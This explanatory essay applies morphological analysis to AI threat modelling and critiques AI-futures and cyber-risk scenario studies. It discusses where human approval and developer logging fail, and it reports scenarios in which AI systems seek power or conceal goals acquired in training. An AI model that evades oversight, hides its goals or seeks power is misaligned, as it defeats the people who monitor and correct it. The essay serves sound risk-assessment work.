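Five dimensions form 10 pairs, which Ritchey calls blocks. Six blocks compare two four-valued dimensions and contain 16 pairs of values each. The other four blocks involve the three-valued dimension and contain 12 each. The total is 96 + 48 = 144. There is also a shortcut, which avoids writing out the blocks:

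D = ½ [(v₁ + … + vₙ)² − (v₁² + … + vₙ²)].

Squaring the sum counts each product of two different dimensions twice and adds the square of each dimension, so the formula subtracts the squares and halves the rest. For the rescue model, that gives ½ (361 − 73) = 144.

Judging pairs takes less work because one judgement can rule out many configurations. Two dimensions with four values each form 16 pairs of values, and each pair occurs in 48 of the field's 768 configurations. If the group finds one pair impossible, it can delete all 48 without looking at them.

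The advantage of checking pairs of values instead of whole configurations grows with the number of dimensions. With four values per dimension, going from five dimensions to nine raises the number of configurations from 1,024 to 262,144 and the number of pairs from 160 to 576. The advantage is small in a very small field, since three dimensions of four values have 64 configurations and 48 pairs.

Ritchey writes that a field of 100,000 configurations needs no more than a few hundred judgements, which is right when each dimension has only a few values. Five dimensions with ten values each also give 100,000 configurations, but they have 1,000 pairs to judge, so long lists of values require many judgements even when there are few dimensions. Checking pairs also misses any three values that are compatible two at a time but not all together, so excluding those combinations needs a separate step.

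### Reasons for excluding a pair

Ritchey separates formal, empirical and normative constraints. A formal constraint is a contradiction in the meaning of the terms. In the bomb-shelter study, a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicted a policy of building only in the largest cities.

An empirical constraint depends on what people know about the world, including what current technology can do. In a study for a disaster research centre in Kobe, the strategy of preventing a hazard was incompatible with earthquakes, because nobody can yet prevent them. Better building methods remained in the field as a way to reduce the damage.

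A normative constraint excludes a combination that the group finds unacceptable for practical or moral reasons. Fire chiefs and engineers working on the rescue model agreed that a service could receive specialised equipment without the training to use it, but they marked this combination as bad policy because the equipment was expensive and in short supply.

Zwicky used only two marks, possible and impossible, because he worked by hand. Ritchey's software allows more, and he normally uses three, shown here with their meanings for each type of constraint.

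| Mark | Formal | Empirical | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| – (possible) | No contradiction | A good fit, or what one would expect | Acceptable, even desirable |
| K (borderline) | No contradiction | Unlikely or far-fetched, but not impossible | Debatable |
| X (impossible) | A contradiction in terms | Impossible or not viable | Unacceptable in practice or morally |

Only an X removes configurations. A group can also define its own flags, for example to mark combinations that are possible but absurdly expensive, or ones that new technology might allow. Ritchey warns against using too many degrees, because a fine scale suggests more knowledge than the group has.

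The order of the judgements matters too. In the 2002 article, Ritchey allows only formal and empirical judgements at first, so that the group finds out what is possible before it discusses what is desirable. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) still advises care with normative constraints and wants the group to label them clearly.

### A field with six dimensions

The small morphological field below illustrates the method on AI deployments. It is not a published model, and it leaves out much that a full threat model would need.

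| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Access | Internal, hosted, open weights |
| Tools | None, read-only, acting |
| Network reach through tools | None, approved sites, open internet |
| Human approval before effects | All, flagged, none |
| Memory across sessions | No, yes |
| Developer logs every run | No, yes |

Access means the widest form in which the developer has made the model available. Without this rule, two values would apply when a developer both publishes a model's weights and hosts it on its own servers. Ritchey's 2022 article allows dimensions where several values hold at once, as long as the group defines them properly. Here each dimension takes exactly one value, to keep the counting simple.

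Under approval, "all" means a person approves every action before it takes effect, and "flagged" means a person sees only the actions that a rule or filter picks out. Memory means the model can use material from earlier sessions. "Developer" always means the organisation that trained the model, even if another company built the product around it.

The field has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 324 configurations. Its six dimensions form 15 blocks. Six blocks combine two three-valued dimensions and have 9 pairs of values each. Eight combine a three-valued dimension with a two-valued one and have 6 pairs each. The last block combines memory with logging and has 4 pairs. That makes 54 + 48 + 4 = 106 pairs to judge, about a third of the number of configurations.

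### Going through the blocks

For each block, Ritchey first asks whether the two dimensions constrain each other directly. If every value of one can occur with every value of the other, the group leaves the block blank. In the AI field, 13 of the 15 blocks are blank. For example, a company can connect an internal model to the open internet or give it no tools. Someone who has downloaded a model can approve all of its actions or none. Even a model without tools can have any level of approval, since a clerk might read all, some or none of a chatbot's replies before customers see them.

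The block for tools and network reach contains two contradictions. A model with no tools cannot reach approved sites or the open internet through its tools, so both pairs get an X. The constraint is formal because it follows from the definition of the dimension, so no new technology will change it.

The block for access and logging contains one X, which marks public weights as incompatible with the developer logging every run. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy on a disconnected computer, and the developer will have no record of it. This constraint is empirical. It would no longer hold if every computer able to run the model reported each use to the developer, which is conceivable but far from how people use downloaded models now. The constraint also depends on the word "every", because a developer that publishes weights can still log the runs on its own servers. A dimension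 called "developer keeps logs" would therefore have no incompatible pair here.

Several other pairs look impossible until the group defines the terms. A model can be "hosted" and have "no network reach", even though users reach it over a network, because the dimension covers only what the model can reach through its tools. Similarly, a developer may log every run of a model that has no memory, because the logs are for the developer's staff and the model has no access to them.

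The pair "no tools" and "memory" is harder to judge. In some products the model calls a tool to save and retrieve notes, while in others the surrounding software inserts earlier material into the conversation without a tool call. In this field, a tool is software that reads or changes something outside the product, so the pair is possible. If the group counted the memory store as a tool, the pair would be a formal contradiction and the group would eliminate 15 more configurations. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague definitions like this one, and he expects a group to have to reword its dimensions after a first attempt.

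One pair, read-only tools on the open internet, deserves a K because it is possible and fairly common but only partly read-only. These tools are not supposed to change anything, but a request for a web page can carry private data to whoever owns the site.

Network reach needs the value "none" because a model with no tools would otherwise be incompatible with every value of the dimension, and all the ordinary chatbots would be excluded from the field. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring at least one compatible value in each case. If there isn't one, the group has to add a value such as "none of the above" or "not relevant".

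### The 210 configurations that remain

The formal exclusions remove 72 configurations, because each of the two pairs occurs in a ninth of the field. The empirical exclusion covers a sixth, or 54, but the formal exclusions already removed 12 of those. This leaves 324 − 72 − 42 = 210 configurations, or 65% of the field.

Multiplying the remaining options gives the same number. Tools and network reach now have seven permitted pairs instead of nine, and access and logging have five instead of six. With three levels of approval and two values for memory, the total is 7 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 210.

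An analyst can now fix one value and see which configurations remain possible. Ritchey's software works this way, so a finished field can be used to explore "what if" questions. Choosing open weights leaves 42 configurations, none with full developer logs, while choosing internal or hosted access leaves 84 each. Choosing the open internet leaves 60, and the model has tools in all of them.

Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% of configurations survive in most morphological fields, though he does not list the fields behind the figure. At that rate, between 3 and 32 of the 324 configurations should remain. The AI field keeps far more because the people who set up a deployment can choose most of its settings independently. In the rescue model, by contrast, many dimensions are levels of resources that ought to rise together, so a high level of one tends to rule out a low level of another.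 For example, a full preparedness plan does not fit with basic education only.

A high survival rate is not a flaw in itself. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often keep many configurations, because it is hard to rule out developments with confidence. An analyst who treated 10% as a target would have to exclude configurations without good reason.

The percentage also depends on how the group draws the table. If it combined tools and network reach into one dimension with seven values, leaving out the two contradictions, the field would have 252 configurations. The same 210 deployments would remain, but they would be 83% of the total. Some of Ritchey's critics would prefer this table because they regard dimensions that contradict each other as bad modelling. Ritchey replies that such contradictions can be informative. In the shelter study, one of the contradictory dimensions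 came from a study of costs and technical feasibility and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction showed a real conflict over policy. The overlap between tools and network reach reveals no such conflict, but separate rows are easier to read.

Ritchey also uses the marks to decide how finely to divide a dimension. The group can merge two neighbouring values if they have the same marks throughout the field, and should split a value if it groups together cases that differ in a way that matters elsewhere.

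Merging needs more care in threat modelling than in his examples. The exclusions don't distinguish internal from hosted access, read-only from acting tools, approved sites from the open internet, memory from no memory, or any of the three levels of approval from one another. Merging values on that basis alone would reduce the 210 configurations to nine, and an agent that can delete files would share an entry with one that can only read them. A threat modeller should therefore merge two values only if they also make no difference to the harm. "Acting" probably needs splitting, because it covers both saving a draft and sending a payment.

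### A company rule against 20 configurations

Suppose the company that developed the model forbids any use of the open internet without human approval. In Ritchey's terms, this is a normative constraint. An X on the pair "open internet" and "no approval" would remove 20 configurations and leave 190. The 20 is the product of two kinds of tools, five permitted pairs of access and logging, and two values for memory.

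Deleting them makes sense if the company is deciding how to run its own systems. The rescue model had a similar purpose. Its users wanted to find out which improvements in preparedness would most help their response to accidents, so they had no reason to consider buying equipment that nobody could use.

A threat model also has to cover what other people may do, because a company's rule against a configuration does not stop others from using it. Of the 20 configurations, 8 are internal, 8 are hosted and 4 use open weights. The company can apply its rule directly to the internal ones. For hosted models, it can write the rule into its terms of service, but customers build their own agents and may connect them to tools that the company doesn't know about. The company has no control over the 4 configurations with open weights.

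The rule can fail inside the company too. An employee may switch off approval to meet a deadline, or the actual settings may differ from those managers believe they chose. The rescue study had signs of this problem. The mismatch between equipment and training seemed a trivial example, but Ritchey reports that this and similar issues had caused trouble in the past. A model meant to explain what goes wrong in rescue services would therefore have needed to include some of the combinations the fire chiefs marked as unacceptable.

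The 20 configurations are also among the most dangerous in the field. Half of them have acting tools, like those of an unsupervised coding agent with a command line and internet access. If the analyst deletes the 20 configurations, the threat model will look safest where safety depends on people following a rule.

It is better to flag the 20 configurations and keep them. The field then still has 210 configurations, and the rule appears as a safeguard that may fail. The analyst can ask who enforces the rule, how anyone would notice a breach and what would happen next. Ritchey has a flag for combinations that are possible but need a decision from senior managers, and it would suit this case. He keeps those managers out of the workshops because they tend to dominate, and shows them the flagged pairs afterwards.

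The rule also shows why Ritchey insists on direct connections. Tools and approval are connected here only through network reach, so the mark on network reach is enough. An analyst might also mark acting tools as incompatible with no approval, reasoning that acting tools usually come with internet access and that internet access needs approval. That X would delete another 20 configurations, all of which the rule allows, including a coding agent that works unsupervised on a machine with no network connection. Ritchey finds that newcomers often make this mistake because they look for incompatibilities in every block.

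Deleting a possible configuration is a worse mistake than keeping an impossible one, because nobody will look at the deleted configuration again, while keeping an impossible one only wastes somebody's time. The empirical exclusion is the most open to doubt of the field's exclusions, but it is also fairly safe, since the developer would have had better records in the configurations it removes.

Ritchey wants the group to write down its reasons during the session, before anyone forgets them. He expects readers to challenge open pairs as well as excluded ones, and to ask for an example of any combination the group considers possible. For the AI field, the record could look like this:

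| Pair | Mark | Type | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, approved sites | X | Formal | Network reach means reach through tools | Removes 36 |
| No tools, open internet | X | Formal | Network reach means reach through tools | Removes 36 |
| Open weights, developer logs every run | X | Empirical | Anyone can run a copy offline | Removes 42 more |
| Read-only tools, open internet | K | Empirical | A web request can carry data out | Keeps all |
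| Open internet, no approval | Flag | Normative | Company rule, which does not bind others | Keeps all, flags 20 |

### The choice of dimensions

A common objection is that the results depend on what the group puts into the table. *Morphological Analysis*, a University of Udine handbook, lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with the warning that building the table takes critical judgement and that poor thinking will produce weak results.

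Ritchey's main reply is that the method exposes poor definitions, because a group cannot say whether two values are compatible until it agrees what they mean. The example of memory and tools supports him. He also treats the choice of dimensions as provisional, and the group revisits it whenever it has difficulty judging a pair, with help from an outside facilitator who has no stake in the result.

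These replies address badly defined dimensions but not missing ones. The AI field, for example, does not record whether users can fine-tune the model, and checking the 106 pairs would not reveal this omission.

Adding fine-tuning as a yes-or-no dimension would double the field to 648 configurations and add 32 pairs of values to check. It would also add an empirical exclusion, since a developer cannot prevent people from retraining weights they have downloaded. After all exclusions, 378 configurations would remain. In the original table, each hosted configuration covers both a deployment in which customers can retrain the model and one in which they can't, so an analyst would have given both the same rating.

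In *Wicked Problems and Genuine Uncertainty*, a chapter of his 2011 book on the method, Ritchey concedes that some possibilities cannot be listed in advance. He compares two questions about the year 2500. Nobody knows what Sweden's population will be, but it will certainly be a number between zero and some very large figure. If the question is about scientific discoveries, nobody can list even the categories of possible answers. He says that collecting more information will not remove this second kind of uncertainty, because the information does not exist yet. He therefore describes a good field as one that covers as many of the potential solutions as possible, whereas Zwicky wrote of deriving all of them.

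The dimensions of AI deployments are easier to identify for the near future than for the distant one. Anyone can inspect the settings of current products, but a new kind of product may need a dimension that those settings don't reveal. The morphological field therefore needs a date, and somebody has to review it.

### Agreement between groups

The other common objection is that judgements about pairs are subjective. Two competent groups could mark the same field differently, and a single mark can greatly change how many configurations survive. If one group decided that a developer could log every run of an open-weights model after all, 252 configurations would survive instead of 210.

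Ritchey answers that the marks and written reasons leave an "audit trail" that lets others follow and dispute each judgement. However, a clear record does not make a judgement correct or show that another group would have judged the same way.

Ritchey has also run trials in which different groups assessed the same fields. The 2002 article says that comparing the results helped to clarify the policy issues and showed how a group's make-up affects its judgements. It does not report the number of groups or how often they agreed. Ritchey claims only that the process is reproducible "in a certain sense", and trials without published results cannot support much more than that.

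A proper test would be easy to run on the AI field, but percentage agreement, the obvious measure, would mislead. Suppose two groups each mark 3 of the 106 pairs with an X and choose completely different ones. They would still agree on the other 100 pairs, or 94%, only because both groups left those pairs open.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p with the agreement c that would arise by chance if each group kept its own proportion of marks:

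κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p is 0.943 and c is 0.945, so kappa is about −0.03. Anyone testing the method should report kappa or a similar measure, along with the pairs on which the groups differed. The number of configurations that survive under each group's marks would also be useful, since some disagreements hardly affect it.

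Ritchey says in the 2011 chapter that people with conflicting interests seldom agree on one solution, and that it is enough for them to understand and accept each other's reasons for disagreeing. In threat modelling, a disputed pair should stay in the field with both sides' reasons recorded beside it, because marking it with an X would settle the dispute in favour of those who think the danger impossible.

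## A study of AI futures with fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to advanced AI, using a field with a stated 15,116,544 combinations. Their dimensions mostly describe possible futures rather than single deployments, and include how fast AI improves, how many organisations have it and how strictly governments control it. None covers which tools a model has, what it can connect to or who approves its actions. The study matters for threat modelling because it replaced the group discussion of pairs with a survey and software, which is a tempting shortcut for any large field.

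Kilian and colleagues published a version in the journal *Futures* in August 2023 and revised the manuscript again that November, so criticisms of the 2022 text may not apply to the later versions.

### Fourteen dimensions and a survey

Six of the 14 dimensions concern technological change, three concern the social and technical surroundings, and five concern control, such as safety techniques and international governance. Each has three or four possible values, called conditions. For example, the "transition" dimension, often called takeoff, covers how quickly AI becomes far more powerful. A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer. Two moderate takeoffs, one unexpected and one driven by planned competition, last from months to less than a decade. In a fast takeoff, a system goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days.

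The researchers contacted universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, and online forums on AI safety. They asked people to rate each condition's likelihood and, separately, its impact on society and security, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample. Recruiting through safety forums probably also favoured people who were already worried. A call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, described the impact questions as "especially vague and hard to judge", which may explain why fewer people answered them.

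| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | Under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | 20–40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion | Centralised (one laboratory or government programme) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| | Multipolar (leading companies in several countries) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Decentralised (widely available) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Transition | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
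| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Respondents rated the classic AI catastrophe scenario, in which one laboratory's system suddenly outstrips everything else, as fairly unlikely but very high in impact. They were more worried about AI systems that seek power or influence, which scored 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood.

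### From ratings to four scenarios

After averaging the responses for each condition, Kilian and colleagues combined the conditions in pairs. They calculated each pair's likelihood and impact by averaging the respective values for its two conditions. They then calculated correlations between the ratings and drew networks of the conditions with the strongest links. Finally, they divided the pairs into four groups using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points with similar values into a chosen number of groups. They assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a narrative for each group.

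| Scenario | Takeoff and diffusion | Arrival | Main danger | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, decentralised | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate, multipolar | 2042–2062 | Change too fast for institutions | Among the more plausible |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, through networks of agents | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals in runaway networks | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
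| Emergence | Fast, centralised | Before 2042 | Failures and power-seeking | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

K-means grouped the pairs using only their two scores, so pairs with close numbers fall in the same group whether or not their conditions could occur in the same world. As a result, Shadow Intelligent Networks contains conditions that conflict. Its narrative describes a network of low capability, but it uses the condition "AI ecology", which the appendix defines as systems that reach human and superhuman ability in several domains. It also combines wide distribution with multipolar diffusion, although these are two values of the same dimension.

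The correlations don't solve the problem, because they are between people's ratings rather than between events. For example, ratings for the dominant class of risk and for technical risk had a correlation of 0.994. Kilian and colleagues treat such figures as signs that a change in one condition could influence another. A simpler explanation for many of them is that pessimistic respondents rated several bad conditions highly. This pattern could produce a strong correlation even between two conditions that cannot occur together.

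### Whether anyone judged the pairs

Kilian and colleagues describe a cross-consistency assessment that removes "logically inconsistent value pairs", but the only example they give is duplicate, self-referenced entries. The call for participants described something closer to Ritchey's method, in which each pair, such as a fast takeoff with moderate distribution, would be ranked by how consistent it was. The 2022 manuscript does not identify any pair of different conditions that was excluded as inconsistent, or who made the judgements.

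The numbers are hard to check because the manuscript gives several counts of its conditions. Most of the text says 47, while two passages on method say 42. The multiplication behind the fifteen million has four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three, which makes 46. The first 14 lists in the appendix also contain 46 conditions, but a fifteenth list adds three scenarios for superintelligence, for a total of 49. Each count implies a different field, if every dimension has three or four conditions:

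| Conditions | Dimensions | Combinations | Pairs across dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 14 | 4,782,969 | 819 |
| 46 | 14 | 15,116,544 | 981 |
| 47 | 14 | 20,155,392 | 1,024 |
| 49 | 15 | 45,349,632 | 1,119 |

Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they had removed redundant and inconsistent ones. That is more than 46 or 47 conditions allow, and one more than the maximum for 49. The fifteenth list seems to have been in the data, since conditions with names such as "ASI 2" (artificial superintelligence) appear in the network results. Most likely, the consistency step removed only pairs of conditions from the same dimension, which nobody could choose together anyway. If the software counted each pair twice, once in each direction, there would be only 560 different pairs, and the step must also have removed pairs from different dimensions, for which the manuscript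 gives no reasons.

Some combinations would have been easy to exclude. Low capability means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and a fast takeoff ends in superintelligence, so the two are contradictory by definition. Marking this pair with an X would remove a sixteenth of the field, or 944,784 combinations.

Checking the pairs would also have exposed problems with the timeline dimension. All of its values assume that advanced AI arrives eventually, so low capability has no obvious timeline value to pair with unless the group adds one such as "never". The appendix gives the middle period as 20 to 50 years, but the results give it as 20 to 40. The period's dates also overlap with those of the "under 20 years" condition between 2035 and 2040.

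A full assessment of the 46 conditions would have taken 981 judgements of pairs, or about 16 hours at a minute each. That is a lot for one workshop, but a survey could have divided the work. If each of the 79 respondents had judged 47 pairs instead of rating 47 conditions, every pair could have had three or four judgements.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what distant observers might detect of future civilisations, gives an example of recorded judgements. People scored each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency, using arguments from Anthropic's Claude, and kept the pairs that scored 2 or 3. This left three scenarios for the world's politics, economy and society. For threat modelling, this cut-off would be too strict because it would remove pairs that are merely unlikely.

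### Averaged likelihoods

One worked example in Kilian and colleagues combines artificial general intelligence, with a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff, with 0.55. They average the two and give the pair a likelihood of 0.53. This cannot be right if the numbers are probabilities. If general intelligence has a 51% chance of arriving, the chance that it arrives and something else also happens is at most 51%. For any two events A and B,

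max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

In this example the limits are 0.06 and 0.51. If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The correct figure depends on how much one event affects the chance of the other, which separate ratings don't measure.

The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the smaller of their probabilities, but the average of two different probabilities always does. When the two probabilities are equal, the average is correct only if neither event ever happens without the other. The error is much larger for whole scenarios. Fourteen conditions with a likelihood of 0.6 each have an average of 0.6, but if they were independent, the chance of all fourteen would be 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.0008.

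Averaging also hides contradictions. A slow takeoff, which takes decades or longer, is hard to reconcile with advanced AI in under 20 years, yet the two conditions average 0.375. A fast takeoff in under 20 years is coherent but averages only slightly more, at 0.435.

The study reports its scores as percentages, and a caption gives arrival in 20–40 years "almost 70 percent probability". But the scores don't behave like probabilities, since those for the three arrival periods add up to 1.51 when at most one period can be correct. Kilian and colleagues could reply that the scores are ratings of plausibility, but even then the average reflects only how plausible each condition seems separately.

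For threat modelling, averaging the impacts is at least as harmful. A pair's average score can never be worse than the score of its worse part, but in deployments the danger often comes from the combination. Access to private files may be fairly safe in a system with no outside connection, and so may web access in a system that holds no secrets, but an agent with both can leak the files. A method that averages the two would miss this however many combinations it covered.

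### Five scenarios from the UK government

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) took the opposite approach and used very few combinations. It developed its scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts across the project. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) begins with 27 uncertainties, although its table lists 28. With two outcomes each, 27 uncertainties would have given 134,217,728 combinations. GO-Science grouped them under five headings (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation) and gave each heading two extreme outcomes, which left 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

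The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. Five dimensions with two outcomes each give 40 pairs of outcomes, so checking pairs took more judgements than checking the 32 combinations directly. The results can depend heavily on a few exclusions, since four can be enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13. The methodology chapter does not name the excluded pairs, so readers cannot challenge them.

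GO-Science scored the final scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Dimension | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science acknowledges that its two-outcome axes are "unrealistically binary", and it restored detail when it wrote the narratives. It left out new UK policies so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios. It also left out largely benign futures.

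Grouping the uncertainties also had a drawback. The safety heading covers whether people can control a system, whether they can interpret it, whether it copes with a new deployment context and whether it runs critical services. Such an axis would make it hard to distinguish a well-behaved model in charge of a power grid from an unreliable one with no access to anything important.

The five scenarios also omit any combination of closed access and unsafe AI. Both scenarios with open access have low safety scores, and all three with tightly controlled access have high ones. An official who used only these five might therefore conclude that keeping models closed makes them safe.

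GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) filled this gap. It lowered the safety score of Knife's Edge from 4 to 1, merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI and renamed the result Take-Off. In this scenario, the United States controls access to the leading systems, which conceal goals they acquired in training. The update also made labour displacement a sixth axis and added a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth. Six axes with two extremes each give 64 combinations, but GO-Science does not report eliminating combinations or making a shortlist again. It says it used the same method as before and rewrote the scenarios using research, workshops and peer review.

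Five narratives are much easier to use in a policy meeting than 15 million combinations, and GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the original set. But the narratives cannot replace a list of deployments, because a single scenario contains thousands of different products. GO-Science recommends that policy teams develop more specific versions for their own areas.

### The forecasts since 2022

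Kilian and colleagues first posted their manuscript on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their respondents' preferred period for advanced AI was roughly 2042 to 2062. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that researchers expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years earlier than a similar group had fourteen months before, depending on the wording of the question. This shift makes ratings from 2022 poor evidence of what experts think now, although it comes from a different survey with different questions and does not show how Kilian and colleagues' respondents would have changed their answers.

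GO-Science's original scenarios were not predictions, and its update gives no likelihoods either, but some of the values are now out of date. In 2023, the low extreme for capability was AI limited to "call and response" with human oversight. By 2026, GO-Science was describing agents that complete long tasks with little human involvement, and even its new minimum for 2030 is AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

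The low-capability condition in Kilian and colleagues' field, under which AI would improve only marginally on the systems of 2022, is also out of date. Deleting it would remove a quarter of the field's combinations (3,779,136) and leave 11,337,408.

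## Choosing scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and method

Governments also ask AI companies to write scenarios. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for developers of the most advanced models to identify the large-scale, or "systemic", risks a model poses and to build scenarios for each one. It names four of these risks in advance: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

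The Code also lists sources of risk for developers to consider. Some belong to the model, such as its capabilities. Others are dimensions of a deployment configuration, including affordances such as tool access, release strategy and level of human oversight. The Code contains no instruction to combine these sources and no procedure for choosing scenarios. A developer could discuss open weights under release strategy and unsupervised agents under oversight, but never consider an unsupervised agent that runs on open weights.

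Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes the underlying duties binding, and a company can follow the Code to show that it meets them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. They therefore need a way to decide which scenarios to write and when to stop.

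### Five attackers, sixteen sectors and seven methods

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, proposes a way to choose scenarios. The method is meant for all four of the Code's named risks, though SaferAI has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The first step is to list the combinations of attacker, target and method and select scenarios from them. The later steps estimate how much damage each scenario would cause per year, with and without AI.

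- The attacker is graded on a scale from the research institute RAND, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).
- The target comes from official US and UK lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and energy.
- The vector is the type of attack. The starting point is a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which has seven categories, including phishing and malware.

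SaferAI reports 560 possible combinations but does not show the multiplication. With five levels of attacker and seven categories of attack, a total of 560 requires 16 targets (5 × 16 × 7 = 560). The US list has 16 sectors, so SaferAI probably counted that list alone.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), describes the selection. It first groups the sectors into four types of target. With seven attack categories, that would leave 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations. However, the paper also replaces the categories with fuller descriptions of attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step in a longer sequence, and it doesn't give a new total. The four groups include 13 sectors. They omit dams, nuclear sites, and food and agriculture, which are on the US list, and the paper doesn't explain why.

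From these combinations, Murray and colleagues kept nine scenarios, which they refined over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts.

| Attacker | Type of target | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraud by deceptive messages |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion; theft of passwords for sale |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Disruption of online services; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
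| OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large facility |
| OC5 | Governments, defence and communications | Espionage |

Cost is one reason to keep so few scenarios. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of the project, a full set of estimates from human experts costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks for each scenario. At that rate, all 560 would cost $5.6 million and take one team 86 years, working on one at a time. SaferAI could afford human estimates of AI's effect for only one of the nine, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, it used language models told to answer as cybersecurity experts.

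Five levels of attacker and four types of target form 20 pairs, and the nine scenarios cover only five of them. Each level of attacker appears with only one type of target, so a difference between the OC3 and OC4 results could come from the attacker's skill or from the target. No scenario includes the fourth type of target, which covers transport and emergency services. The *Methodology* says it is designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with these gaps, although it later says that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled.

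### A dimension that came back

Murray and colleagues considered five dimensions and kept three. They dropped the attacker's intent because they thought it followed from the attacker and the vector, and the target's level of defence because it followed from the target. Removing a dimension that depends on others is sensible and keeps the number of combinations small.

A target's sector doesn't fully determine its defences, though, since a large bank and a small one differ in how well they can defend themselves. Murray and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI helps attackers reach larger and better-defended victims, so they had to reintroduce size as a factor. Two pairs of scenarios in the final set therefore differ only in the size of the victim: ransomware against a small or large company, and sabotage of a small or large facility.

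If size had been a dimension from the start, with two values, the 560 combinations would have become 1,120, and the analysts would have had to decide for every attacker whether size mattered. As it is, the set does not compare sizes for amateurs or for the most capable states.

### Weak attackers and strong targets

The *Methodology* selects scenarios in two stages. The first uses historical data and plausibility to remove combinations. The second identifies scenarios where AI is likely to make a difference by giving attackers new capabilities, letting them carry out more attacks (which SaferAI calls throughput), or enabling something that was previously impossible (novelty).

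Choosing scenarios from historical data favours attacks that are already common, which conflicts with the rule favouring novel attacks that have never happened. SaferAI tries to balance the two by including "a few novel aspects" in otherwise familiar scenarios, but it does not say how many or how to choose them. The companion paper instead selects scenarios by historical prevalence, realism and expected help from AI, and removes near-duplicates. It no longer has a separate rule for novelty, and all nine scenarios describe attacks that defenders already know.

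The order of the stages makes the conflict worse. An attack that AI might newly make possible by definition looks implausible without AI, so if analysts first delete whatever is implausible today, few such attacks remain when they apply the novelty rule.

Murray and colleagues give an example of an unrealistic scenario, an attack on critical infrastructure by amateurs, who they say are generally unable to carry one out. Their critical infrastructure group names four sectors, so excluding this pairing removes 1 × 4 × 7 = 28 of the 560 combinations. In Ritchey's terms, this is an empirical constraint. It is difficult to apply here because it rests on the amateurs' lack of skill, and the project's purpose is to study how far AI can make up for that.

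Defining attackers by the operations they perform can hide how much AI helps them. RAND's scale grades operations, and Murray and colleagues turn it into a scale of attackers by defining an OC3 attacker as one who performs at most OC3 operations. Under a literal reading of this definition, an amateur who uses AI to carry out an OC3 operation is no longer an OC1 attacker. It would then remain true that OC1 attackers cannot carry out advanced attacks, however much AI helped them. To avoid this, analysts have to define an attacker's level by what the attacker could do without AI. They can then ask separately what the same person could do with it.

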